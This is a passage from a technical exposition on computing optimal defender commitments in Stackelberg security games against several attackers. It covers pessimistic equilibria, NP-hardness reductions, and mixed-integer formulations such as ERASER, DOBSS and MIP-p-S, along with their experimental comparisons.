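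2. **Check for an interior.** Solve a linear program for the largest $\varepsilon$ such that some plan makes every attacker prefer its target, or one inseparable from it, by at least $\varepsilon$ over all the others. Discard the pattern if no positive $\varepsilon$ is possible.
3. **Solve the max-min program.** Maximise the defender's payoff within the region, counting the worst of the inseparable targets for each attacker. Ties with other targets are allowed at this stage, because the defender can step back from them.
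4. **Choose the best pattern.** If no attacker is tied with a separable target under its plan, that plan is the answer.
5. **Step back if necessary.** Otherwise solve one more program, which finds the plan with the largest margin $\varepsilon$ among those whose payoff is within $\alpha$ of the limit.

In the example with the depot and the office, the interior check removes the one pattern that no coverage produces. The best of the other three has a loss of 8.07 and leaves attacker A indifferent between the two targets, so the algorithm continues to the last step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that step returns a coverage of about 0.847, at which A prefers the depot by 0.375.

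De Nittis and colleagues treat any such tie as proof that no plan attains the limit, which is stricter than necessary. If A valued the office at 6, A's tie at 0.8125 would be harmless and the defender could use the tied plan itself. The defender would then lose up to $\alpha$ unnecessarily in the last step, which matters little if $\alpha$ is small.

De Nittis and colleagues timed this search on random games, running 20 of each size with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. With a limit of 7,200 seconds per game, it reached 65 actions per player with two attackers but only four with nine. That limit allows about 1.7 seconds per pattern in the largest games with two attackers and less than 0.03 seconds in the largest with nine, so the running time depends on the size of each program as well as the number of patterns.

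These tests measure speed and provide little evidence of how often pessimism changes the answer. When payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous range, inseparable targets and regions without an interior practically never occur, so the pessimistic limit equals the strong equilibrium value.

### When a strong commitment is unstable

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal for almost all payoff tables with one follower. In 2026, Bulinski and colleagues studied the best plan itself rather than its value. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if, at the leader's chosen mixture, the follower has another best response that gives the leader strictly less.

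In their main theorem, the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, and it is either pure or both mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a pure best commitment is stable with probability one. The proof starts from the fact that a unique best commitment must be a corner. If it is mixed, the follower has at least two best responses there, and the probability that both give the leader the same payoff is zero.

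The small game of rows and columns has the same follower payoffs as their two-by-two example. At the even mix, the leader earns 3.5 if the follower goes right but only 1.5 if it goes left. If the leader's payoffs are $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, a best commitment at the even mix is stable only if $a + c = b + d$. Here the sums are 3 and 7, so the commitment is not stable.

A tie could still be harmless if the leader's payoffs from the two responses were almost equal, but Bulinski and colleagues limit this possibility too. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the wrong response lowers the leader's payoff by at most $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta/W$, for large $W$. A leader whose best commitment is mixed should therefore generally not play it exactly, but can nearly always approach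 the optimistic value with a nearby commitment.

The theorem assumes one follower and a finite table in which every cell can vary independently, so it does not directly cover security games, where the same few payoffs fill many cells. For example, suppose two guards protect three targets, and the attacker prefers the first target even when a guard is always there. One guard stays at that target and the other can go anywhere, so the defender has many best plans, some of them random, and all of them are stable. The reasoning behind the theorem still applies to the depot-and-office game, because A's choice at the tie would be harmless only if the tie fell at exactly 0.8125, and it falls at 8/9.

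## Why the computation becomes hard, and when it stays easy

The game with the depot and the office took four linear programs, one for each attack pattern. With 100 targets and 20 attackers there are $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ patterns, too many for any computer to work through. The search from region to region skips many patterns, but when there are many attackers and many targets, almost certainly no method is always fast.

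Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Here the input is the list of payoffs, weights and guards. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would prove that P equals NP, which hardly anyone expects.

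### From one attacker to many

Solving one linear program per target finds the best defence against one attacker in polynomial time. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) states that this attacker must be able to put all its resources into a single target. The problem is NP-hard against even one attacker who strikes several targets, and it quickly becomes NP-hard if each guard has to follow a schedule that covers several targets.

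The NP-hardness that Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 applies when the number of attackers has no upper limit, even if the attackers are independent, meaning that none affects another's payoffs. It holds whether all of them strike or only one appears. (When attackers do affect one another's payoffs, even two can rule out any useful approximation, as Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, report in their survey of known results.)

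The leader's best strategy against many attacker types is hard even to approximate. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to*, showed that with $k$ attacker types and leader payoffs of zero or more, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a share of $1/k^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best payoff for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, unless P equals NP. This holds even if each attacker has only two actions. With $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ the share is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 1% for 10,000 attacker types. The theorem is about growth in $k$ without limit, so it does not show that any particular game is hard.

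De Nittis and colleagues proved a similar result for games in which the leader's payoff does not depend on who attacks. The leader's payoff in the 2009 construction does not depend on the attacker's type either, although they present their result as stronger than the 2009 one. Their addition is a proof that covers the pessimistic equilibrium as well as the optimistic one.

### Finding a clique by solving a game

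The proof is a reduction, which turns any instance of a known hard problem into a game. The hard problem here is finding the largest clique in a graph. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are linked in pairs, and a clique is a set of vertices that are all linked to one another. If the vertices are people and the links join those who know each other, the task is to find the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else.

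Take four vertices. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, and vertex 4 is linked only to vertex 3, so the largest clique is {1, 2, 3}. The game has one attacker for each vertex, and the leader has one action for each vertex. Each attacker chooses "in" or "out", and the leader earns 1 for every attacker who chooses in. For a graph with $r$ vertices, the attackers' payoffs follow three rules:

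- "In" pays an attacker $r$ if the leader plays that attacker's own vertex, and 0 otherwise.
- "Out" pays 1 if the leader plays the attacker's own vertex or one linked to it.
- "Out" pays $1 + r^2$ if the leader plays any other vertex.

With $r = 4$, the last payoff is 17. If the leader plays vertex $j$ with probability $y_j$, the attackers expect the following payoffs.

| Attacker | "In" pays | "Out" pays |
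|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4y_1$ | $1 + 16y_4$ |
| 2 | $4y_2$ | $1 + 16y_4$ |
| 3 | $4y_3$ | $1$ |
| 4 | $4y_4$ | $1 + 16(y_1 + y_2)$ |

If the leader divides the probability equally among the vertices of a clique, exactly the attackers in that clique choose in.

| Leader's probabilities for vertices 1 to 4 | Attackers who choose in | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 3 and 4 | 2 |
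| 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | None | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | None, or 3 (who is indifferent) | 0 or 1 |

No plan can give the leader a payoff larger than the size of the largest clique. An attacker chooses "in" only if the leader plays that attacker's vertex with probability at least $1/r$, because "out" always gives the attacker at least 1. Suppose attackers 1 and 4, who are not linked, both chose "in". The leader would then have to play vertex 4 with probability at least 1/4, so "out" would give attacker 1 at least 5, but "in" can never give more than 4. The same argument applies to any two vertices without a link, so the attackers who choose "in" always form a clique.

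The construction works only if each vertex counts as linked to itself, which De Nittis and colleagues do not state. In an ordinary graph no vertex is linked to itself, so under a literal reading "out" would give attacker 1 an expected payoff of $1 + 16(y_1 + y_4)$, which is always more than $4y_1$. Every attacker would then choose "out" under every plan, and the leader would earn nothing whatever the graph.

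A computer can write down the game quickly, because each of the $r$ attackers has $2r$ payoffs, so a graph with 1,000 vertices gives 2 million numbers. A polynomial-time method for finding the best plan would therefore find the largest clique in polynomial time. Because the leader's payoff equals the size of the clique, a plan that earned half of the best payoff would also give a clique half as large as the largest. Zuckerman had shown that even approximately finding the largest clique is hard, and this result carries over to the game. Letchford and colleagues used nearly the same payoffs but started from the opposite problem, finding the largest set of vertices with no links between them.

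The small graph also shows why gradual improvement can fail to find the best plan. The plan that attracts attackers 3 and 4 earns 2, and the best plan earns 3. If the leader moves in a straight line from the first plan to the second, attacker 4 leaves after 8% of the way, and attackers 1 and 2 join only after 96%. In between, the leader earns 1.

### A separate proof for security games

The clique game is not a security game, because attacker 1's payoff for choosing "out" depends on which vertex the leader plays. In a security game, the payoff from striking a target depends only on whether that target is guarded. With this restriction, a game with two targets and one guard is easy for any number of attackers, because each attacker adds at most one switching point, whereas the clique game is hard even though each attacker has only two actions.

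Security games with many targets can be hard to solve. Li and colleagues proved that security games with attacker types are NP-hard, even if every type strikes only one target and every guard can protect any target. They knew of no earlier proof of this, although ARMOR had been solving such games since 2007.

The reduction starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause is true when at least one of its literals is true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, take the clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or $y$". The game has one target for each of the four literals, plus a bonus target and a punishment target, and it has two guards, one per variable. Guarding a literal's target every night represents setting that literal to false.

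The defender gets 1 from an attack on the bonus target, loses heavily from an attack on the punishment target, and gets 0 from an attack on a literal. None of these payoffs depends on whether the target is guarded, so guards affect the defender's payoff only by changing which targets the attackers choose. The eight attackers fall into three groups, and each attacker cares about only a few targets.

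| Attackers | Targets they consider | When they do something other than strike a literal |
|---|---|---|
| Four counting attackers, one per literal | That literal and the bonus target | They strike the bonus target if the literal is guarded every night |
| Two pair attackers, one per variable | The variable, its negation and the punishment target | They strike the punishment target if both literals are sometimes guarded |
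| Two clause attackers, one per clause | The literals in the clause and the punishment target | They strike the punishment target if all of these literals are sometimes guarded |

This behaviour arises, for example, if a literal is worth 1 unguarded and 0 guarded to every attacker who considers it, the bonus target is always worth 0, and the punishment target is always worth 1.

The defender can earn 2 in total only by sending two counting attackers to the bonus target, which requires a guard at two of the literals every night. This uses both guards, so the other two literals are never guarded. The pair attackers ensure that the defender does not guard both a variable and its negation, and the clause attackers ensure that each clause contains an unguarded literal, which counts as true. If the defender guards "not $x$" and "not $y$", both variables are true, both clauses hold, and the defender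 earns 2. If the defender guards "not $x$" and "$y$", both literals in the second clause are guarded, so that clause's attacker strikes the punishment target.

A formula with $v$ variables and $z$ clauses gives a game with $2v+2$ targets, $v$ guards and $3v+z$ attackers. The defender can earn $v$ exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the payoffs are small numbers. Li and colleagues make the loss at the punishment target infinite, but a loss of 1 would be enough, since the guards can never send more than $v$ attackers to the bonus target. Satisfiability is NP-hard even with three literals per clause, so the game is hard even if no attacker considers more than four targets.

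The proof assumes that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. For instance, a counting attacker is only just willing to strike the bonus target when the literal is guarded every night. The assumption is not essential. In the example, raising the bonus target's value to 0.01 and lowering the punishment target's to 0.9 removes every tie from the winning plan, and the argument still holds.

In security games with several attacker types, a Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play may be easier to compute than the best commitment. This reverses the usual order for two players with an explicit payoff table, where the best commitment takes polynomial time and researchers believe that finding a Nash equilibrium does not. Li and colleagues give an algorithm for these security games that starts from a Nash equilibrium with no guards and adds guards gradually, adjusting the attackers' choices along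 the way. In random games with equal numbers of attackers and targets, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to that number, although the only upper bound they could prove is exponential. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) still lists as unsolved whether a polynomial-time method exists. A defender who commits cannot simply use the equilibrium plan, because with several attacker types it generally differs from the best commitment.

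### Few attackers or few targets

Both reductions need many attackers and many options for the leader. The clique game has as many leader actions as attackers, and a formula with 100 variables gives 202 targets and more than 300 attackers. If either the number of attackers or the number of leader options stays fixed while the other grows, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

With a fixed number of attackers, the number of attack patterns is a fixed power of the number of targets, so solving one linear program per pattern takes polynomial time. De Nittis and colleagues show that this holds for both optimistic and pessimistic equilibria. The computation can still take a long time, because with 50 targets, three attackers require 125,000 programs and six require 15.6 billion.

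The region-by-region search of Personnat and colleagues takes polynomial time when the number of leader actions is fixed, or the number of targets if the defender chooses coverage directly. Suppose one guard is always at one of five targets, and there are 20 attackers. Each attacker can be indifferent between the two targets in any of ten pairs, which gives at most 200 boundaries in a four-dimensional space. These create at most 66 million regions, compared with 95 trillion patterns of target choices. Solving 66 million small programs is a large but feasible computation.

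### When the defender loses what the attackers gain

The number of attackers and targets matters much less if every attack costs the defender exactly what the attacker gains from it. Suppose that a success at the depot costs the defender 10 if A is responsible and 4 if B is, and that a success at the office costs 5 and 8. These are the attackers' own values from the running example. Each attacker chooses the target with the higher expected payoff, so the defender loses the larger of two amounts to each:

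$$L(x) = \max(9-6x,\; 1+3x) + \max(3.6-2.4x,\; 1.6+4.8x).$$

Each maximum is convex, meaning its graph only bends upwards. The sum of convex functions is also convex, so $L$ has no jumps, and any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest overall. The original game has jumps because the attacker compares one pair of lines and the defender's loss depends on another, whereas here the two pairs are the same.

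A single linear program finds the minimum. It introduces an unknown for the loss to each attacker and requires it to be at least as large as the attacker's payoff at every target:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & v_A + v_B\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_A \ge 9-6x, \quad v_A \ge 1+3x,\\
& v_B \ge 3.6-2.4x, \quad v_B \ge 1.6+4.8x, \quad 0 \le x \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

Minimising pushes $v_A$ and $v_B$ down until each equals the larger of its two lines, so we can solve the program without knowing in advance which target each attacker will strike. The total loss falls from 12.6 at $x = 0$ to 10.27 at $x = 5/18$, then more slowly to its minimum of 9.53 at $x = 8/9$, and rises after that. At the minimum, the defender loses 3.67 to A and 5.87 to B. A is indifferent between the targets there, but the defender loses 3.67 whichever one A picks.

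For $k$ attackers and $n$ targets, the program minimises $\sum_i w_i v_i$ subject to $v_i \ge A_{i,t}(c_t)$ for every attacker $i$ and target $t$, and to the usual limits on the guards. With 20 attackers and 100 targets, it has 120 unknowns and 2,000 constraints on the attackers' payoffs, whereas solving each combination of attacked targets separately would require $10^{40}$ programs. The same approach works when the defender plans for the worst attacker, since the maximum of convex functions is convex.

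The computation also stays easy if the defender's loss is a fixed positive multiple of the attacker's gain, plus a constant. For example, a thief might always cause twice as much damage as the loot is worth. The multiple and the constant can differ between attackers, because the multiple only changes the attacker's weight. For each attacker, however, the multiple must be the same at every target. In the original example it is not, because the defender loses 2.5 times what B gains from a success at the depot, but only 0.75 times at the office.

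Solving the easy program instead of the real game can therefore give the wrong plan. If A makes two of every five attacks, the program's solution is a coverage of 5/18. The true losses then average 4.25 per attack, even if B breaks its tie in the defender's favour, while a coverage of 8/9 would reduce them to 4.11.

### What a simple plan can guarantee

When the defender's payoffs are non-negative, planning only for the most valuable of $k$ independent attackers guarantees the defender at least $1/k$ of the best total payoff, as in the game with the two gangs. If the attackers have weights, the most valuable is the one who gives the defender the highest weighted payoff.

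The hardness result means that no fast method can guarantee a much better share in general. In the clique game, a leader who plans only for attacker 3 may end up with a small share by playing vertex 3 all the time, which earns 1 when 3 is possible. On a graph with a large clique, the same approach could earn 1 when 100 is possible.

Letchford and colleagues use a slightly better version that takes almost no extra computation. Their proof begins with a leader who picks one attacker at random and uses the best plan against that attacker. With probability $1/k$ this is the attacker who appears, and the leader then does at least as well as under the best overall plan. The leader can instead test each of the $k$ plans against all the attackers and keep the best, which cannot do worse than the random choice.

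The depot and office example shows the benefit of this test. To make the payoffs non-negative, suppose the defender earns 10 minus the loss for each attack. The defender can earn at most 7.80 against B alone and 6.33 against A alone, so the basic rule plans for B and covers the depot on 5/18 of nights, for a total loss of 9.53. This equals the total in the modified game only by coincidence. Testing both plans against both attackers shows that the plan made for A has a total loss of 8.07, which is the lowest possible.

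For a defender who counts losses, though, the guarantee means little. The best plan in this example loses 8.07, so it earns $20 - 8.07 = 11.93$ on the new scale. Half of that is 5.97, so the guarantee allows a loss of 14.03. Adding a larger constant to make the payoffs positive would weaken the guarantee further without changing any of the plans.

No comparable guarantee exists for a defender who plans for the worst attacker without using probabilities. Letchford and colleagues built games in which the leader either can earn 1 against every type or must earn 0 against at least one, and showed that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, even if each type has only four actions. Any fast method that guaranteed any fixed share of the best result would tell them apart.

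## Solving larger games with mixed-integer programs

With 8 attackers and 40 targets there are about 6.6 trillion attack patterns, far too many to solve a separate linear program for each. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, covers all of them at once. Here those variables represent which target each attacker strikes. The problem is still NP-hard, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the game. But a solver can usually rule out large groups of patterns together, and it often solves games of this size in minutes.

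### A yes-or-no variable for each attacker and target

Let $q_{i,t}$ be 1 if attacker $i$ strikes target $t$ and 0 if not, with $\sum_t q_{i,t} = 1$ for each attacker. In the game above, 320 such variables replace the list of patterns. The program must also make each attacker's choice a best response. It does this with one more unknown per attacker, the highest expected payoff $v_i$, and a large constant $M$:

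$$0 \le v_i - A_{i,t}(c_t) \le M(1-q_{i,t}) \qquad \text{for every attacker } i \text{ and target } t.$$

The left-hand inequality makes $v_i$ at least as large as attacker $i$'s payoff at every target. If attacker $i$ strikes $t$, the right-hand side is zero, so $v_i$ equals the payoff at $t$ and no other target gives a higher payoff. If the attacker strikes elsewhere, the right-hand side is $M$, and the inequality imposes no restriction as long as $M$ is large enough.

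The defender's payoff, $\sum_i w_i \sum_t q_{i,t} D_{i,t}(c_t)$, is not linear because it multiplies the unknowns $q_{i,t}$ and $c_t$. The formulations below differ mainly in how they remove this product.

### ERASER: a second switch

ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources) uses the same trick again. It introduces an unknown $f_i$ for the defender's payoff from attacker $i$ and lets a constraint limit $f_i$ only at the target under attack. Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote it in 2009 for a single attacker. Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2019), in *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations*, set out the version for several:

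$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i w_i f_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & f_i \le D_{i,t}(c_t) + M(1-q_{i,t}) && \text{for every } i, t,\\
& 0 \le v_i - A_{i,t}(c_t) \le M(1-q_{i,t}) && \text{for every } i, t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t q_{i,t} = 1, \quad q_{i,t} \in \{0,1\} && \text{for every } i, t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t c_t \le m, \quad 0 \le c_t \le 1 && \text{for every } t.
\end{aligned}$$

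Maximising raises each $f_i$ to the only upper bound in force, the defender's payoff at the target that attacker $i$ strikes. The last line describes the coverage that $m$ guards can provide if each can protect any one target. For guards with more complicated duties, the defender replaces this line with a linear description of the coverage they can provide.

For the depot and the office, a single variable per attacker is enough: $q_A$ is 1 if A strikes the depot and 0 if A strikes the office, and likewise $q_B$. Writing $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the defender's losses gives

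$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \ell_A + \ell_B\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \ell_A \ge 9-6x - M(1-q_A), \qquad \ell_A \ge 1.2+3.6x - Mq_A,\\
& \ell_B \ge 9-6x - M(1-q_B), \qquad \ell_B \ge 1.2+3.6x - Mq_B,\\
& 0 \le v_A - (9-6x) \le M(1-q_A), \qquad 0 \le v_A - (1+3x) \le Mq_A,\\
& 0 \le v_B - (3.6-2.4x) \le M(1-q_B), \qquad 0 \le v_B - (1.6+4.8x) \le Mq_B,\\
& 0 \le x \le 1, \qquad q_A, q_B \in \{0,1\}.
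\end{aligned}$$

The optimum is $x = 8/9$ with $q_A = 1$ and $q_B = 0$. This gives $v_A = 3.67$ and $v_B = 5.87$. The losses are 3.67 and 4.40, for a total of 8.07, as before.

ERASER is a small program, with 840 binary variables and fewer than 100 others for a game with 70 targets and 12 attackers. In the single-attacker tests of Kiekintveld and colleagues, it solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 guards in 13.3 minutes, although there are about $10^{60}$ ways to place those guards.

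### How large M should be

If $M$ is too small, the program excludes good plans without warning. Suppose the defender sets $M = 3$ everywhere in the example. When B strikes the office, the constraint for B at the depot becomes $7.2x - 2 \le 3$, which rules out any coverage above 0.694. The solver then returns $x = 0.694$ with a loss of 8.53 and reports this plan as optimal.

An $M$ that is too large causes two other problems. First, solvers have limited precision and commonly accept 0.99999 as 1. If $M$ is a million, that rounding leaves a slack of 10, more than any payoff in the example, so an attacker could appear to choose a target that is far from its best. Second, a large $M$ slows the search by weakening the bounds it depends on.

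Casorrán and colleagues therefore calculated a separate value of $M$ for each attacker and target. For the attackers' constraints in a security game, it is $\max_s A^u_{i,s} - A^g_{i,t}$, the attacker's highest possible payoff at any target minus the lowest at target $t$. For the defender's constraints, it is the same calculation with the defender's payoffs, $\max_s D^g_{i,s} - D^u_{i,t}$. They call these values the tightest, but they can be slightly larger than necessary, because $M$ matters at target $t$ only when the attacker strikes elsewhere, so the maximum only needs to cover the other targets.

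| Constraint | Value from Casorrán and colleagues | Maximum over the other target only |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff at the depot | 6 | 1 |
| A's payoff at the office | 8 | 8 |
| B's payoff at the depot | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| B's payoff at the office | 4.8 | 2 |
| Defender's loss at the depot | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Defender's loss at the office | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The correction changes only the target that holds the highest payoff, so it matters much less with 70 targets than with two.

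### Relaxations and branch and bound

A solver begins with the LP relaxation, an ordinary linear program in which each $q$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Every feasible solution of the MILP is also feasible in the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum loss is a lower bound on the true minimum.

With $M = 100$ in every constraint, the relaxation of the example sets $q_A$ and $q_B$ to about 0.51, which loosens the constraints they control by about half of $M$. The resulting lower bound on the defender's loss is −92.2 (a gain), far below the true minimum of 8.07. The bound rises to 2.98 with the values of $M$ from Casorrán and colleagues, and to 4.09 with the smaller values in the last column.

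To close this distance the solver uses branch and bound. With the smallest values of $M$, a search of the example could go like this:

1. Solve the relaxation. The bound is 4.09, and both $q_A$ and $q_B$ are fractions (about 0.47).
2. Split on $q_A$. If A strikes the depot, the bound rises to 7.76. If A strikes the office, it rises to 8.52.
3. Take the branch with the lower bound and split on $q_B$. If B strikes the depot, the loss is 14.67. If B strikes the office, it is 8.07, and both variables are whole numbers, so this is a real plan.
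4. Return to the branch where A strikes the office. No plan there can lose less than 8.52, so the solver discards it without asking what B does.

The search solved five linear programs, one more than trying all four patterns. It saves work in larger games, because a discarded branch near the top of the tree can contain billions of patterns. Tighter bounds let the solver discard branches earlier, so researchers have put much work into the formulations.

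### DOBSS: replacing the product with new variables

DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), the program behind ARMOR, came a year before ERASER and works for any Stackelberg game, whether or not payoffs depend only on coverage. Let $j$ run over the defender's assignments of guards, let $\pi_j$ be the probability of assignment $j$, and let $R^i_{j,t}$ and $C^i_{j,t}$ be the payoffs to the defender and to attacker $i$ if the defender uses $j$ and the attacker strikes $t$. DOBSS gives the product $\pi_j q_{i,t}$ its own variable, $z^i_{j,t}$. In a slightly tidied form, the program is

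$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i w_i \sum_{j,t} R^i_{j,t}\, z^i_{j,t}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_j z^i_{j,t} = q_{i,t} && \text{for every } i, t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t z^i_{j,t} = \pi_j && \text{for every } i, j,\\
& 0 \le v_i - \textstyle\sum_j C^i_{j,t}\,\pi_j \le M(1-q_{i,t}) && \text{for every } i, t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t q_{i,t} = 1, \quad q_{i,t} \in \{0,1\}, \quad z^i_{j,t} \ge 0 && \text{for every } i, j, t.
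\end{aligned}$$

The objective is now linear. The first constraint makes $z^i_{j,t}$ zero at every target that attacker $i$ does not strike. The next constraint then assigns the full probability $\pi_j$ of each assignment to the one target the attacker does strike, so $z^i_{j,t} = \pi_j$ there, which is the product it stands for. This constraint also links the attackers, because $\pi_j$ is the same for all of them. The line with $M$ is the best-response condition from before.

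The DOBSS objective contains no $M$, so a poor choice of $M$ does less harm. In the example with $M = 100$, the DOBSS relaxation gives a bound of 2.66, compared with ERASER's −92.2. However large $M$ becomes, the DOBSS bound stays at or above 2.4, the loss if both attackers robbed the office while the guard was there.

Paruchuri and colleagues proved that DOBSS takes exponentially less work than merging the attackers and solving one linear program per pattern. The saving comes only from the smaller size of each program, so a defender who keeps the attackers separate already has it. In the worst case, branch and bound still visits as many end points as there are patterns, but it rarely does in practice.

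The weakness is the index $j$. The Los Angeles airport game, with its 784 assignments, needs 25,088 of the $z$ variables, which is manageable. Five guards and 20 targets already give 15,504 assignments against a single attacker. On random games of that size, Kiekintveld and colleagues measured an average of 4.68 minutes for DOBSS and 0.002 seconds for ERASER. (A single attacker needs no yes-or-no variables at all, so the comparison measures the benefit of working with coverage and does not bear on the NP-hard part of the problem.)

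### MIP-p-S: products without M

Casorrán and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their MIP-p-S, where $p$ is the number of attackers and S stands for security, uses products of coverage and choice. The variable $y^i_{s,t}$ stands for $c_s q_{i,t}$, the probability that target $s$ has a guard and attacker $i$ strikes target $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i w_i \sum_t \left[ D^g_{i,t}\, y^i_{t,t} + D^u_{i,t}\,(q_{i,t} - y^i_{t,t}) \right]\\
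\text{subject to}\quad & A^g_{i,t}\, y^i_{t,t} + A^u_{i,t}(q_{i,t} - y^i_{t,t}) \ge A^g_{i,s}\, y^i_{s,t} + A^u_{i,s}(q_{i,t} - y^i_{s,t}) && \text{for every } i, s, t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t y^i_{s,t} = c_s && \text{for every } i, s,\\
& \textstyle\sum_s y^i_{s,t} \le m\, q_{i,t}, \quad 0 \le y^i_{s,t} \le q_{i,t} && \text{for every } i, s, t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t q_{i,t} = 1, \quad q_{i,t} \in \{0,1\} && \text{for every } i, t.
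\end{aligned}$$

In the objective, $y^i_{t,t}$ is the probability that attacker $i$ strikes $t$ and meets a guard, and $q_{i,t} - y^i_{t,t}$ is the probability that it strikes $t$ and meets none. The first constraint is the condition that striking $t$ is at least as good for the attacker as striking $s$, multiplied through by $q_{i,t}$. If the attacker does not strike $t$, every term is zero, so the constraint holds without an $M$. The next line makes all attackers face the same coverage, as in DOBSS. The line after that limits the guards to $m$ and each coverage to 1, again multiplied by $q_{i,t}$.

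The relaxation of MIP-p-S allows the defender's plan to be split into parts, weighted by the fractions $q_{i,t}$, so that in each part attacker $i$ strikes a target that is best against that part's coverage. With one attacker, splitting the plan does not help the defender, for the same reason as in Conitzer and Korzhyk's single program with a go-between. The relaxation is therefore exact and the whole-number requirement is redundant, as Casorrán and colleagues proved. With several attackers, the only source of error is that the relaxation may split the same plan differently for each attacker, which is impossible with a real plan.

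For the depot and the office, the error happens to be zero. The relaxation returns 8.07 with whole numbers for $q_A$ and $q_B$, so the solver finishes without branching.

The drawback of MIP-p-S is its size. It has a $y$ variable for each attacker and each pair of targets, so a game with 70 targets and 12 attackers needs 58,800 of these variables and about as many best-response constraints. Each linear program in the search therefore takes longer to solve, and MIP-p-S is faster overall only if its smaller search tree makes up for the extra time.

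### What the experiments found

Casorrán and colleagues first compared formulations for general games. D2 generalizes ERASER and has $M$ in two places, and MIP-p-G generalizes MIP-p-S. They generated 270 random games with 10, 20 or 30 actions for each player and 2, 4 or 6 attacker types. In half of the games all payoffs were between 0 and 10, and in the other half about a tenth could be as high as 100. They limited the solver to three hours per game. For the security games they replaced D2 and MIP-p-G with ERASER and MIP-p-S, and DOBSS with a compact version that uses coverage.

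The table gives the mean gap at the first node of the search, before any branching. A gap of 100% means the relaxation's payoff is twice the true optimum.

| Games | D2 or ERASER | DOBSS or its compact version | MIP-p-G or MIP-p-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, payoffs of similar size | 117.68% | 23.01% | 9.94% |
| General, some large payoffs | 103.44% | 40.74% | 5.17% |
| General, all | 110.56% | 31.88% | 7.56% |
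| Security, payoffs of similar size | 241.26% | 38.87% | 3.09% |
| Security, some large payoffs | 168.37% | 18.66% | 0.35% |
| Security, all | 204.82% | 28.76% | 1.72% |

These results agree with the theory. Casorrán and colleagues proved that the relaxation of MIP-p-G is never looser than that of DOBSS, which is never looser than that of D2, and that the same order holds for the security versions. All the programs used their calculated values of $M$, and ERASER's figures would be far worse with $M$ set to a million.

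Formulations with tight bounds were not always fast to solve. In general games, DOBSS and MIP-p-G performed about equally well when payoffs were of similar size, and MIP-p-G did better when some payoffs were large. In the smaller security games (10 to 50 targets and 2 to 8 attackers, with payoffs of similar size), ERASER was the fastest for about 80% of the games, but MIP-p-S was the fastest on the hardest ones. To test whether that trend continued, Casorrán and colleagues ran 300 larger security games with 30 to 70 targets, 6 to 12 attackers, and enough guards to cover a quarter, a half or three quarters of the targets. Within 30 minutes, MIP-p-S solved 95% of them, the compact DOBSS 56% and ERASER 45%.

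Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 on a newer computer with a different solver (*Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*). Their timings for eight attackers, with payoffs of similar size, suggest that solving time depends a good deal on the number of guards.

| Targets | Guards | MIP-p-S (seconds) | ERASER (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 46 |
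| 20 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| 30 | 8 | 21 | 617 |
| 30 | 22 | 197 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 86 | 701 |
| 40 | 20 | 832 | 456 |
| 40 | 30 | 227 | 28 |

MIP-p-S did far better when guards were scarce, and ERASER did better when they could cover three quarters of the targets. Most real defenders are short of guards, which favours MIP-p-S, but the comparison used only five random games of each size, so the pattern may not always hold. The same study tried a method that works directly with the assignments and adds them to the program a few at a time. It had not finished after three hours with eight attackers and 40 targets.

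The advantage of MIP-p-S was clearer when guards had more complicated duties. In games where each guard could protect one target or two adjacent ones, with payoffs of similar size, MIP-p-S had an average gap of 0.06%, compared with 62.3% for ERASER.

### Splitting the problem by attacker

With all of these programs, a general-purpose solver handles the whole game. Other methods use the attackers' independence. *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) solves small games with a few attackers first and uses the results to rule out patterns in the full game. This works because, if no plan makes a target the best choice for one attacker alone, no pattern with that attacker at that target is possible. In addition, the defender's result against a whole pattern cannot be better than the sum of the best results against each attacker separately.

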